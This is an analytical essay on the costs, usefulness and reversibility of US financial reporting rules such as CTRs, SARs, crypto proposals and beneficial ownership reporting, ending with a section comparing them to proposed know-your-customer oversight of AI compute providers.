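GAO also asked what agencies would have done without CTRs, which is a better test of their value. An estimated 90 percent could have used suspicious activity reports (SARs) instead, and 64 percent could have done so about as efficiently. Many agencies could therefore do without CTRs, but some of the SARs they would use instead exist only because of CTRs. From 2019 to 2023, banks reported more than 900,000 instances a year of structuring, which means splitting up cash transactions to avoid a CTR. People would have no reason to do this if large deposits went unreported.

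The most cited figures on suspicious activity reports (SARs) come from a 2018 survey of 19 large banks, which the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* summarises. In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 SARs. Among the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4 percent of SARs and an average of 0.44 percent of currency transaction reports. If the 4 percent held for all 640,000 SARs, law enforcement followed up roughly once for every 600 alerts the banks reviewed.

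The institute represents banks, which would like lighter duties. Its measure is also narrow, because an investigator who finds everything she needs in a SAR has no reason to contact the bank. The 4 percent is therefore better read as a minimum for the share of SARs that proved useful than as an estimate.

### Cases that involve a report

Officials prefer to measure the share of investigations that involve a report, which produces much higher percentages. According to the IRS, the main subject appeared in at least one Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) filing in almost 89 percent of the criminal investigations it opened in fiscal year 2025. Its agents searched BSA data in 94 percent of cases.

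These figures don't show that the reports helped. The IRS investigates people who handle a lot of money, and such people tend to appear in CTRs whether or not they cheat on their taxes. If, hypothetically, 70 percent of similar business owners who were never investigated also had a filing, the 89 percent would be much less impressive. The IRS gives no such comparison.

The share of investigations that began with a report, 11.7 percent, is more informative, because the IRS might never have opened some of these cases without the reports. The Cato Institute (2026) infers from declines in this share that reports have become less valuable four years in a row, but the share could also fall because agents are finding more cases by other means. Cato attributes the 11.7 percent to suspicious activity reports alone, whereas the IRS counts all Bank Secrecy Act filings.

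About 15.4 percent of active FBI investigations in fiscal year 2023 were "directly linked" to SARs and CTRs, according to RegReport's *In '23 annual review, FinCEN shows how money laundering reports linked to...* (2024). For fiscal year 2024, the ABA Banking Journal gives a range of 16 to 40 percent, depending on the crime. A link may mean that a report exposed a drug ring, or that it helped an agent find a suspect's second bank account a little sooner.

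Better figures would require agencies to record what a report contributed, and few do. GAO estimated that 13 percent of agencies track their use of CTRs. Of the 23 that described their tracking, two measured results such as convictions. Some agencies also told GAO that they don't mention CTRs in court records or warrants, so a researcher couldn't reconstruct the contribution from case files either.

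### The share of criminal money seized

Critics often say the authorities catch about 1 percent of criminal money. Davidson told the July hearing that only 1 percent of laundered proceeds are intercepted. The National Law Review cites a study of reporting systems with a similar figure, that law enforcement is believed to freeze and confiscate less than 1 percent of the criminal funds passing through the international financial system each year. *U.K. Think Tank Report Criticizes International AML Reporting Regimes*, in Money Laundering News, attributes the study to a British think tank.

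Calculating such a percentage means dividing the money seized by the total amount of criminal money, which nobody knows. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts 2006) collects some of the estimates. In 2001 the FBI put the amount laundered worldwide at between $600 billion and $1.5 trillion. If governments confiscated a hypothetical $10 billion a year, that would be 1.7 percent of the lower estimate and 0.7 percent of the higher.

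Whether the definition of criminal earnings includes tax evasion matters even more. One set of estimates that Takáts cites put American criminal earnings in 2000 at 2.3 percent of GDP without tax evasion, and tax evasion at another 5.6 percent. Including tax evasion more than triples the total and cuts the apparent success rate by the same factor. An estimate that adds up transfers can also count the same money several times, because a launderer may move $1 million through five accounts.

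The confiscation rate is probably low on any reasonable definition, but confiscation is only one purpose of suspicious activity reports (SARs). An investigator may use a SAR to convict a fraudster who has already spent the money, which adds nothing to the amount seized.

A smaller figure is more reliable because it comes from counting actual cases. FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, told the same hearing that its programme for getting stolen money back had intercepted more than $1.8 billion since 2015 and recovered more than $1 billion for at least 6,000 American victims. Recoveries therefore averaged roughly $90 million a year, although some may have depended more on victims' complaints than on routine reports from banks.

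### Why do estimates of the cost differ so much?

Davidson also told the hearing that complying with the BSA reportedly costs $52 billion a year. A month earlier, he and French Hill, who chairs the full committee, had put the figure at $59 billion in a letter to FinCEN, according to Orrick's *House Financial Services Committee Republicans urge FinCEN to finalize BSA rule* (2026). Other published figures are much lower:

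| Annual cost | Cited by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $2.4 billion | Bank Policy Institute | BSA compliance at the 19 large banks it surveyed |
| $5 billion to $8 billion | Cato Institute | The whole system, based on official estimates of the hours the work takes |
| $52 billion | Davidson, July 2026 | BSA compliance, without a breakdown |
| $59 billion | Hill and Davidson, June 2026 | BSA compliance across the financial sector, without a breakdown |

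Much of the difference probably comes from what people count as compliance. Official estimates are based on how long a task takes. GAO used FinCEN's average of 8 minutes per CTR to calculate a cost of about $3.40. Some bank representatives thought that was reasonable, but others told GAO the true figure was between $10 and $81, because managers and specialists check the form after a clerk fills it in. At one bank, the branch manager's review alone can take 45 minutes.

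Even the highest of these figures explains little of the larger totals. The 21.5 million CTRs filed in fiscal year 2025 would have cost

21.5 million × $3.40 ≈ $73 million

or, at $81 each, about $1.7 billion. That is around 3 percent of $52 billion. If the larger totals are anywhere near right, most of the money goes on other work, such as monitoring transactions, checking customers and running compliance departments. Filing fewer CTRs would then save much less than the headline figures suggest.

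None of the totals separates out what banks would spend without the rules. Banks would still want to know who their customers are and to catch fraud, if only to protect their own money. The rules cost only what banks spend beyond that, which is less than the whole compliance budget.

The Cato Institute divides its cost estimate of $5 billion to $8 billion by the number of people convicted. It gets at least $7 million per conviction using IRS sentences for money laundering, and $107 million to $178 million using the FBI's convictions. The large gap between these results is a reason to distrust the method. The method also treats money laundering convictions as the system's only result, so it ignores reports that helped convict someone of tax fraud or drug dealing.

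### Crying wolf

In *Testimony of Greg Baer*, Baer explained to senators why banks report when in doubt. He asked them to imagine police officers who are most likely to lose their jobs for failing to write a ticket, and who would therefore write a lot of tickets. Takáts, then an economist at Princeton University, worked out how this kind of pressure affects the information the government receives.

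In his model, a bank handles a transfer that may be money laundering. The bank can pay to look into it and get a worrying or reassuring clue, which is usually right. It decides whether to file a report, which also costs something. The government learns whether the bank filed but doesn't see the clue, because a short form cannot convey everything the bank's staff know about a customer. The government then decides how hard to investigate. If it proves laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank, but it never fines a bank for reporting an innocent customer.

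Take 1,000 transfers, of which 10 are laundering, and suppose that the clue is right 90 percent of the time (all the figures in this example are invented). The bank gets a worrying clue about 9 of the 10 laundering transfers and 99 of the 990 innocent ones. If it reports only those 108, the chance that a reported transfer is laundering is

9 ÷ 108 ≈ 8.3 percent

If the bank reports all 1,000 transfers, the chance that a reported transfer involves money laundering falls to 1 percent, which is what the government would have assumed without a report. The government therefore learns nothing from the reports, even though it receives nearly ten times as many.

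The size of the fine determines which of these the bank does. After a reassuring clue, there is still a 1 in 892 chance that the transfer is laundering. The bank will report it if the expected fine for not reporting exceeds the cost of a report. The bank is fined only if the transfer is laundering and the government discovers it. If the chance of discovery is 10 percent, the chance of a fine is 1 in 8,920, so a bank that spends $100 on each report will report everything once the fine exceeds $892,000.

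A fine can also be too low. If looking into a transfer costs $5, the bank spends $5,000 looking into all 1,000 transfers and $10,800 filing 108 reports, for a total of $15,800. By doing so, it avoids a 10 percent chance of a fine on each of 9 laundering transfers, or 0.9 fines on average. If the fine is below about $17,600, the bank would rather not look at all, because the fines it avoids would total less than what it spends.

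As fines rise from zero, successful prosecutions therefore increase, then fall back to their starting level. Takáts calls this an information Laffer curve, after the curve that relates tax rates to tax revenue. Very high fines leave society worse off than no fines, because the bank pays to examine and report every transfer without telling the government anything.

His obvious remedy is to lower the fines, perhaps by promising banks with a good reporting record that they will face none for a time. His less obvious one is to charge banks for each report. Suppose software cuts the cost of a report in the example from $100 to 50 cents. The bank would report everything once the fine exceeded about $4,500, but it wouldn't investigate transfers at all unless the fine was at least about $5,600. No fine would therefore make it both investigate transfers and report selectively. A filing fee of $99.50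 would solve the problem by bringing the cost of a report back to $100, and the government could return the money to the banks as a group so that the industry was no poorer.

Takáts also concluded that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government will investigate more harmful crimes more thoroughly, so a bank that fails to report one is already more likely to be fined. By this reasoning, the tougher penalties in the Patriot Act may have been a mistake.

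His American evidence fits the model but is fairly limited. FinCEN's fines for failing to file SARs rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004, and banks' filings grew faster after 2001 than before. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. But prosecutors may have had other priorities after the September 11 attacks, and the laundering figures omit fraud charges that resulted from a SAR.

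*The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found different results in Italy, comparing banks' reports before and after official inspections. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities took some action afterwards, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is compatible with Takáts's model, which also predicts that pressure helps until it becomes excessive, a point Italian banks may not have reached. But it does show that a rise in filings is not enough to infer that banks are crying wolf.

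The model also assumes that reports work as alarms that prompt new investigations. An investigator who reads incoming SARs to choose her next case has to sort through the useless ones. But one who searches the database for a name sees only the reports that mention it, so millions of reports about other people hardly slow her down. Excessive filing therefore hinders the search for unknown criminals more than it hinders the investigation of known ones.

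### Customers who lose their accounts

A bank worried about a fine can also drop the customer. According to the Cato Institute, the Government Accountability Office found in 2018 that concerns about the Bank Secrecy Act had contributed to banks' decisions to close or limit accounts and to shut branches. Cato also cites a World Bank survey of more than 80 money transfer firms in 13 countries. Almost half of the firms had had their bank accounts closed. Families who use such firms may then have to pay more or switch to informal channels.

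Some people avoid banks for privacy reasons. Cato, citing surveys by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), says that about a third of Americans without an account don't want to provide the personal information that the rules require. GAO reports that privacy was the third most common reason people gave the FDIC in 2021 for having no account. Bankers told GAO that some customers cancel a large transaction or break it up when they learn that they must give their details for the form. The bank must then file a SAR on anyone who breaks it up, even if the person only wanted privacy.

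It is unclear from the evidence how many accounts banks have closed because of the rules. A bank may close a remittance firm's account because the account earns too little, the firm looks suspicious, or checking the firm costs too much, and often for a mixture of these reasons. The compliance totals exclude losses to customers whose accounts were closed, so $59 billion is not the full cost.

### The defenders' case

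People who work with the reports tend to value them more than the percentages suggest. Lormel (2018), a former FBI official, told the Senate that BSA reporting was essential to protecting national security and the economy. In *Carole House testifies to House Financial Services Committee on modernizing illicit finance* (May 2026), House, who has worked at the White House and the Treasury, said that financial records let the government freeze the assets of people who evade sanctions, trace fentanyl money to its source and recover what fraudsters steal. Tax collection and civil fraud cases also depend on records. In her view, removing duties without building something better would weaken all of this.

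This is a good argument for keeping records but a weaker one for automatic reports, because an investigator with a subpoena could get much of the same information from the bank. For this reason, Cato would keep the record-keeping duties and abolish the reports. Defenders can reply that an investigator has to know which bank to ask, and that searching one database finds accounts she didn't know existed. In GAO's survey, about 75 percent of agencies rated information on such accounts a very important feature of CTRs.

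Their other main argument is deterrence. If a drug dealer gives up a scheme because a bank would notice it, the abandoned scheme doesn't appear in any statistic. Officials at most of the law enforcement agencies GAO interviewed said that criminals know about CTRs and change their behaviour to avoid them, often in ways that make the criminals easier to catch.

The price of laundering would be a better guide to deterrence than the amount seized. Takáts cites estimates that launderers charge 5 to 15 percent. At 10 percent, a dealer with $1 million to launder loses $100,000 even if the authorities seize nothing, and some crimes will no longer be worth committing. It is unclear how much of that fee results from reporting duties, since launderers would charge for the risk of prison anyway. Defenders of the rules would have strong evidence if the fee had risen after each extension of them.

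Rules meant to reduce money laundering in one part of the world can cause it to take hold elsewhere and in different forms, according to work by the economist Alessandro Peri and his co-authors described in University of Colorado Boulder's *Research sheds light on unintended consequences of money laundering regulations* (2026). A government that looks only at its own banks would count this shift as a success.

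### Did reports on smaller sums add much?

The system as a whole could be worthwhile even if some extensions were not. The ratchet argument concerns the extensions, and there is some direct evidence about reports on small sums. In fiscal year 2023, agencies opened about 3.4 percent of the past decade's CTRs for more than $50,000 and 2.2 percent of those for less. Investigators therefore find the smaller reports only somewhat less interesting.

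The IRS says that in nearly half of the investigations it opened, the main subject had a currency transaction report (CTR) for less than $20,000. Reports of these smaller amounts can therefore matter, but about 80 percent of the subjects also appeared in a suspicious activity report (SAR), so the IRS might have found many of them anyway. According to GAO, a $20,000 threshold would have cut the number of CTRs in fiscal year 2023 by 65 percent.

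The amount of cash may also be a poor way to choose what to report. In fiscal year 2023, agencies opened nearly 10 percent of the recent CTRs from money services businesses but less than 3 percent of those from banks. They opened more than half of the CTRs that named over 50 people, though these turn up in many searches because they contain so many names.

An estimated 76 percent of agencies told GAO that a higher CTR threshold would make it harder for them to fight crime, and 52 percent thought a lower one would benefit them. They know their own work, so their opinion deserves some weight. But banks and their customers bear most of the cost of the reports, so agencies would probably want more of them even if they were worth less than they cost.

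## When have financial reporting rules been stopped or reversed?

Step 5 of the ratchet argument is that governments seldom reverse extensions of a reporting duty. American regulators have nevertheless dropped several well-known proposals, and in August 2026 the Treasury permanently ended a duty under which companies had already filed reports. Withdrawing a proposal leaves customers under the same rules as before, while repealing a duty reduces the rules they face. How far each decision counts against the ratchet depends on what it removed and how easily a later government could bring the rule back.

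### A quarter of a million comments

On December 7, 1998, four bank regulators proposed requiring banks to set up "Know Your Customer" programmes: the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, the Office of Thrift Supervision and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). Banks would have had to look for transactions that did not match what was normal and expected for their customers, and report any they found suspicious (OCC, 1999). Banks already had to file suspicious activity reports (SARs), but the proposal would have spelled out how closely they had to watch customers to do so.

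Suppose a teacher whose account normally receives a salary of $2,500 a month deposits $7,000 from selling her late mother's furniture. Under the proposal, her bank would have needed a system to flag the deposit and someone to decide whether it was suspicious.

FDIC's *Minimum Security Devices and Procedures and Bank Secrecy Act Compliance* (1999) reports 254,394 public comments. The Federal Reserve received over 17,000 and the OCC over 16,000, and nearly all of these were hostile. Commenters worried mainly about privacy and the rule's burden.

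The proposal drew an unusual mix of opponents. The ACLU, the civil liberties group that had challenged the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) in 1972, belonged to an alliance of organisations from the left, right and centre, and pressed the agencies to accept comments by e-mail. Members of Congress and the banking industry also attacked the proposal, according to Reuters' *US Bank Regulators Drop Know Your Customer Plan*. Banks had reason to object because they would have had to pay for the monitoring and explain it to their customers.

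Somewhat fewer people had thought about the rule than the number of comments suggests. Campaigners claimed in *New online petition for privacy!* that one website had generated more than two-thirds of the comments, which would be about 170,000. But on March 8, 1999, the day the comment period ended, the Associated Press's *FDIC Chief Yields On New Rules* quoted the FDIC's chairwoman, Donna Tanoue, as saying the public had spoken "very loudly and clearly". All four agencies dropped the proposal on March 23, three and a half months after publishing it.

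When the agencies withdrew the rules, they did not drop the duties banks already had. Media Awareness Project's *Anti-Money Laundering Rules Dropped*, a copy of a wire service report, quotes them as saying that the withdrawal did not diminish their support for other laws against money laundering. The campaigners soon warned their supporters that the Federal Reserve was still pressing banks, through a manual, to adopt similar policies.

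Much of the proposal that the commenters had stopped later became law and now applies to the teacher's bank. The Patriot Act added identity checks in October 2001, 31 months after the withdrawal, and FinCEN added a customer due diligence rule in 2016. National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule* explains that banks must now understand their customer relationships, develop risk profiles and monitor for suspicious transactions.

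The commenters gained time by defeating one proposal, but Congress and the regulators could still make another. After the September 11 attacks, a privacy campaign had much less chance of stopping Congress.

### Wallets, mixers and small transfers

A person who owns cryptocurrency can leave it with an exchange such as Coinbase, which knows who its customers are, or keep it in an unhosted wallet, which they control themselves. Regulators can give orders to an exchange, but an unhosted wallet, like cash in a drawer, has no intermediary. If the ratchet argument is right, government will eventually extend its rules to people who avoid exchanges in this way.

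In the last weeks of the first Trump administration, FinCEN proposed *Requirements for Certain Transactions Involving Convertible Virtual Currency or Digital Assets* (2020). According to The Block, a cryptocurrency news site, the rule would have required banks and money services businesses to verify a customer's identity and keep records when the customer made a transaction above $3,000 with an unhosted wallet. They would also have had to report transactions above $10,000 to FinCEN, including several within 24 hours that together exceeded that amount.

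The rule would also have affected people who were not customers of the businesses it regulated. Suppose an exchange's customer paid a carpenter $4,000 in cryptocurrency, and the carpenter kept his wallet on his own phone. The exchange would have had to collect information about the carpenter. National Law Review's *FinCEN Withdraws Proposed Unhosted Wallet and CVC Mixing Rules* notes that such people are often private individuals.

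The industry filed thousands of comments against the proposed unhosted wallet rule, and some lawmakers from the president's own party also opposed it, as CoinDesk's *R.I.P. Unhosted Wallet Rule* (2024) recounts. Critics said that the definitions were too vague and that most wallets could not comply, because no company ran them and could record personal data. A 15-day extension of the comment period probably mattered most, because it left the decision to the incoming Biden administration, whose Treasury never seriously took the proposal up.

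Withdrawing the proposal took a long time, however. CoinDesk reported in August 2024 that the Treasury had formally withdrawn it, but FinCEN published its own withdrawal notice more than two years later.

That notice came with a second one about mixers, which pool cryptocurrency from many users and pay it out again, making payments hard to trace on a public ledger. FinCEN's *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding Convertible Virtual Currency Mixing* (2023) relied on section 311 of the Patriot Act, which lets the bureau declare something a primary money laundering concern and attach special duties to it. FinCEN had never before used this power against a whole class of transactions.

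FinCEN's proposed mixer rule would have required banks and other institutions to report mixing transactions connected with foreign countries, including the wallet addresses and the users' internet addresses. It set no minimum amount and defined mixing broadly enough to include using a wallet once and then discarding it, which some people do for privacy. Coinbase objected that it would have to report large numbers of transactions that nobody found suspicious. Blockworks' *Coinbase, Blockchain Association challenge FinCEN’s proposed mixer crackdown* reports that the Blockchain Association, a trade group, argued that the rule could drive illicit transactions abroad.

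FinCEN (2026) withdrew both proposals on October 5, 2026, and described this as part of the administration's deregulatory agenda. It acknowledged commenters' concern that the definition of mixing could discourage lawful activity and burden institutions. It also cited a July 2025 report by a presidential working group, which accepted that lawful users may want mixers for privacy. But FinCEN still believes criminals use mixers to hinder investigations, and said it might act against them in future.

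A month later, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve withdrew their 2020 plan to lower the threshold for recording transfers from $3,000 to $250. FinCEN's *Agencies Invite Comment on Proposed Rule under Bank Secrecy Act* shows that the lower threshold would have applied only to international transfers. It would still have covered many ordinary people. The average remittance of $390 that a Texas court mentioned in its ruling on the border order is above $250 but far below $3,000.

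FinCEN had defended the $250 figure by saying that criminals were increasingly moving money in smaller transactions, reasoning that fits the ratchet argument. Coin Center, a group that campaigns for cryptocurrency users, called the result "warrantless financial surveillance". The Block reports that the agencies gave three reasons for the withdrawal: more than five years had passed, the industry had changed, and further public input would help. None of the three was that $250 was too low. The thresholds for keeping records and for passing information to the next institution both stay at $3,000, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026).

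FinCEN never finalized these three proposals, so withdrawing them removed no existing duty. It could publish new versions whenever an administration wanted them. Coin Center's director, Peter Van Valkenburgh, welcomed the October withdrawals but warned that the legal authority for similar rules remained, according to Financiarul's *FinCEN renunță la propunerea de raportare a tranzacțiilor* (2026). Party is a poor guide to which administration might use that authority. The first Trump administration proposed the wallet rule and the $250 threshold, the Biden administration proposed the mixing rule, and the second Trump administration withdrew all three.

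### Deleting the owners' names

Company ownership reporting is a better counterexample, because companies had already sent in the data that the Corporate Transparency Act required. On August 11, 2026, FinCEN announced that the interim exemption for American companies was permanent.

The final rule went further than the interim one. A foreign company that registers to do business in the United States must still report its foreign owners, but no longer its American ones. Americans who help set up or register a company do not have to report doing so. Americans who gave FinCEN their details in exchange for an identification number that companies could put on their reports no longer have to keep those details up to date.

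According to Mondaq, FinCEN also plans to work with the National Archives on a single deletion of information that it received before February 11, 2027 and reasonably believes came from an American. People do not need to request the deletion. FinCEN will announce on its website when the process is complete, but it will not confirm the deletion of individual records.

The deletion matters more to the ratchet argument than the exemption does. If FinCEN kept the database, a later administration could start using it again at once, and other agencies would have a reason to ask for access. After a deletion, companies would have to file again, which would take time and money, and many owners would notice and object.

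FinCEN's due diligence rule still requires banks to collect the names of the people who own or control their company customers. The owner of a small American company therefore no longer has to report to the government, but she must still identify herself when the company opens a bank account. The Treasury removed a reporting duty that fell directly on millions of companies but kept the one that works through banks as intermediaries.

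The courts did not force the Treasury to do this. A district court had held the Act unconstitutional in a case brought by an association, National Small Business United, and one of its members, Isaac Winkles. In December 2025 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, reversed that decision. It rejected the claims that Congress lacked power to pass the Act and that the reporting duty violated the Fourth Amendment on its face, meaning regardless of a particular company's circumstances.

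The challengers asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. On August 21, 2026, ten days after announcing the permanent exemption, the government asked the Court to decline. It defended the Act and added that the challengers might no longer have a case because they no longer had to report. The Court had not acted when the National Law Review later described the dispute.

The Act remains law, and an appeals court has ruled in its favour. It lets the Treasury decide which kinds of company are exempt, and the government admitted in its brief that a later administration could cancel the exemptions. That administration would have to issue a new rule and collect the data again, and would probably face new lawsuits, but it would not need a new vote in Congress. Pressure from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which wants the exemption for American owners to end, would give it another reason to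 cancel them.

### Fewer checks, more questions

Some recent changes lighten a duty without ending it. FinCEN's 2016 due diligence rule generally required banks to identify and verify the owners of a company each time it opened an account. Under an order of February 13, 2026, described in FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule*, banks now need to do this only when the company opens its first account, when they learn something that casts doubt on the earlier information, or when their own assessment of the risk calls for it.

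In November 2026 FinCEN proposed to write this relief into the rule itself. Few people seem to want the repeated checks back. WilmerHale, a law firm, sees little value in collecting the same information from the same customer again, according to its *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). The proposal keeps banks' main duty, which is to identify everyone who owns at least 25 percent of a company and one person with significant responsibility for running it.

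The same proposal would tighten the rules for some owners. Banks could no longer accept an Individual Taxpayer Identification Number (ITIN) as an owner's identifying number, so a foreign owner without a Social Security number would have to use a passport or another official document. The proposal would also state expressly that banks may ask about immigration status and permission to work when signs of risk or a supervisor's concerns justify it. The law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *FinCEN Proposes Changes to the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule* (2026) that the proposal defines neither ground, and that banks that ask could face discrimination claims. The public can comment until January 19, 2027.

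WilmerHale expects that Congress, state authorities or a later administration might examine how banks justified such questions. A bank may then get in trouble for asking too much, which could make banks more careful about widening their inquiries. But most of the pressure on banks still comes from penalties for failing to notice something.

In April 2026, FinCEN proposed a broader change to the rules on banks' anti-money-laundering programmes. FinCEN says the rule would let institutions move attention from lower risks to higher ones. It would also stop examiners from replacing a bank's reasonable judgement with their own, and require bank supervisors to consult FinCEN about significant actions. This could reduce the pressure to report when in doubt, since banks would have less reason to fear an examiner's disagreement.

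The April proposal replaced one from July 2024, which would have required a formal risk assessment process and board approval of the programme. Comments on the new version closed on June 9, and House Republicans urged FinCEN that month to finish it. The rule would take effect 12 months after it is finalized. Mondaq's *FinCEN’s Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026) calls the proposal "a small but meaningful step" and notes that it does not revise the requirements for SARs and currency transaction reports (CTRs).

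### Raising the thresholds

Congress has considered a bill that would cut reporting more directly. The Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act (H.R. 1799) would raise the CTR threshold from $10,000 to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. It would also raise certain SAR thresholds, including one from $5,000 to $10,000. ABA Banking Journal's *House committee advances three ABA-backed bills* (2026) reports that the House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 30 to 24 in January 2026, with the support of the American Bankers Association.

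The vote was fairly close, given that the proposal is modest compared with inflation. A threshold with the same value as in 1972 would be about $81,000, so $30,000 would restore only

$30,000 ÷ $81,000 ≈ 37 percent

of the original level. The number of reports would fall a good deal all the same. GAO estimated that even a $20,000 threshold would have cut the CTRs filed in fiscal year 2023 by 65 percent. The regular adjustment may matter more in the long run, because it would stop the threshold from tightening without anyone deciding that it should.

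The Treasury could raise the CTR threshold without Congress. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers in September 2026 that the department was working on higher thresholds and might consider how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). The original 1972 rules similarly exempted established customers whose cash dealings fitted their business. A threshold the Treasury raises by rule would be easier to lower again than one Congress writes into law.

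Law enforcement agencies have a reason to resist both routes, because about three-quarters of them told GAO that a higher CTR threshold would make their work harder. Defenders of the system also want to limit access to records rather than reduce their number. In *Carole House testifies to House Financial Services Committee*, House argued that protecting privacy means letting only people with lawful authority see sensitive financial information, and that it doesn't require eliminating the records. Her approach would answer some complaints about searches, but it wouldn't help a customer who objects to the government having the record at all.

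FinCEN issued a final rule requiring many investment advisers to run anti-money-laundering programmes and file SARs, but in January 2026 it delayed the rule until January 1, 2028 (FinCEN, 2026). Unlike a withdrawn proposal, the delayed rule will take effect unless someone stops it.

### Which rules give way?

The cases differ most in what it would take to bring the duty back, or to start it:

| Duty | What happened | What a government would need |
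|---|---|---|
| Know-your-customer programmes | Withdrawn in 1999, after 3½ months | Later laws and rules already do much the same |
| Reports on unhosted wallets | Withdrawn in October 2026, after almost 6 years | A new proposal |
| Reports on crypto mixing | Withdrawn in October 2026, after 3 years | A new finding and proposal under section 311 |
| Records of international transfers from $250 | Withdrawn in November 2026, after about 6 years | A new proposal by FinCEN and the Federal Reserve |
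| Ownership reports by American companies | Ended in August 2026 | A new rule, and fresh reports from the companies |
| Programmes and SARs at investment advisers | Delayed to 2028 | Nothing, unless FinCEN acts first |

As this table shows, the expansion of financial reporting is not inevitable and can be reversed. A duty on millions of companies ended within a few years of becoming law, and FinCEN has committed to deleting the data. A 2020 plan to track cryptocurrency users beyond intermediaries also failed.

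The older duties have survived much better. Banks still file CTRs under the 1972 rules and SARs under the 1996 ones, and carry out the identity checks that Congress required in 2001. Successful cutbacks have only narrowed the older rules. In 1973 the Treasury stopped making banks copy cheques of $100 or less, and in 2019 Congress restricted seizures for structuring, but record-keeping and the structuring offence both remained. H.R. 1799 would likewise raise the threshold for cash reports without abolishing them.

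Several things may explain this difference. New rules usually begin with a published proposal, so opponents know what to oppose and when to comment, whereas inflation lowered the real value of the $10,000 threshold without one. Investigators have also had decades to build their work around currency transaction reports (CTRs), while few can have come to rely on a new ownership database. The duty to report ownership fell directly on small businesses, which had an association to sue on their behalf, while the cost of a CTR falls mostly on the bank.

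Agencies value CTRs highly, so a defender of the rules could argue that the old duties survive because they are more useful. Usefulness may explain why cash reporting exists, but it hardly explains why the Treasury left the cash threshold alone for half a century while its real value fell to about an eighth of what it was in 1972. Agencies also value having more reports in general, and the Treasury did not show that this figure was the best one.

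The recent cases may not be independent of one another. Apart from the know-your-customer rule, nearly every reversal here came from a single administration between March 2025 and November 2026. These reversals may reflect that administration's preferences more than any lasting limit on reporting. The next administration could have different preferences, and it could undo most of these changes.

Financial surveillance continued or grew in other areas under this administration. FinCEN still required money services businesses near the border to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, and it encouraged banks to look harder at customers who use ITINs. In July 2025 Congress extended the BSA to issuers of payment stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies meant to hold a steady value such as one dollar. In June 2026 regulators set out identity checks for those issuers' customers in FinCEN's *Permitted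 Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026).

The benefits went mainly to American business owners and cryptocurrency users, who were well organised. Over the same period, immigrants and people who send small sums home came under more scrutiny, although the shops that serve them won some protection in court. This suggests that whether rules are tightened or loosened depends partly on who would bear the burden, and that one group's success doesn't offer much reassurance to a group without political influence.

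Step 5 therefore holds up reasonably well for duties that have operated for decades, but poorly for proposals and recent duties. Opponents of an extension have a much better chance of stopping it before the reports start arriving, or soon afterwards, than once a generation of investigators has used them.

### A different direction in Europe

The American withdrawals are also weak evidence of what other governments will do. Since January 1, 2026, a European Union directive known as DAC8 has required cryptocurrency exchanges and firms that hold customers' coins to report to the tax authorities. BTC-ECHO's *Trump greift durch* (2026) explains that these companies must report customers' identities, purchases, sales, exchanges, deposits, withdrawals and year-end holdings. Member states will begin exchanging this data automatically in September 2027, starting with the reports for 2026.

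Someone who buys a small amount of cryptocurrency in Germany can appear in a tax report without having done anything suspicious. The American wallet proposal would have required reports only for transactions above $10,000. The EU measure is meant for collecting tax, so the two aren't exact equivalents, but it covers far more ordinary customers.

Even so, the EU has mostly applied its rules to intermediaries. The directive does not directly cover people who hold coins in their own wallets, unless they use a regulated platform to deposit or withdraw money. European lawmakers also discussed limiting transactions with such wallets to €1,000, but left the limit out of their anti-money-laundering rules.

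## Who is covered by compute oversight now?

As of December 2026, neither American nor EU law requires people to tell a government when they rent a few chips to train a small model. Current duties apply to developers of large models, companies that sell advanced chips abroad, and foreign data centres that rent those chips out. American bank rules covered private depositors from the start, so compute oversight would have to expand more than they did to reach individuals.

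### Egan and Heim's plan

In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed adapting the bank rules to compute, partly because of a gap in export controls. A Chinese company could not buy the most advanced American chips, but it could rent time on them from a cloud provider, which had no duty to identify its customers.

The plan would apply to providers such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle and Nvidia that have enough advanced chips for a training run above the threshold. It could also cover companies that sell the hardware or train models on their own chips, though covering them would probably require new authority from the president.

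If a start-up wanted to rent several thousand chips for three months, the provider would collect its registration documents, address, tax number and list of directors. For key staff and beneficial owners, the provider would also record nationality, home address, date of birth and an official identity number. It would check these details against government registries, ask in general terms what the computation was for, and look into anyone the start-up planned to sublet the chips to.

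During the run, the provider would watch for unexpected activity, such as a customer that seemed to be training a new model after saying it would only run a finished one. The provider would not look at the customer's code or data.

Most start-ups would appear only in the provider's own records. The provider would report to the government any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile. The profile might include being on a sanctions list, having strong links to a country of concern, having unclear funding, or asking for far more computation than the leading models use. Because of that last criterion, a provider might have to report an ambitious but legitimate developer. These reports resemble suspicious activity reports (SARs), except that the government would decide what counts as suspicious.

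The threshold would start at about the computation used to train GPT-4. Because a customer may buy more computation over time, Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, because most customers use far more or far less computation than the threshold. If they are right, halving it would add few customers, and a government would have to lower it much further to reach small ones.

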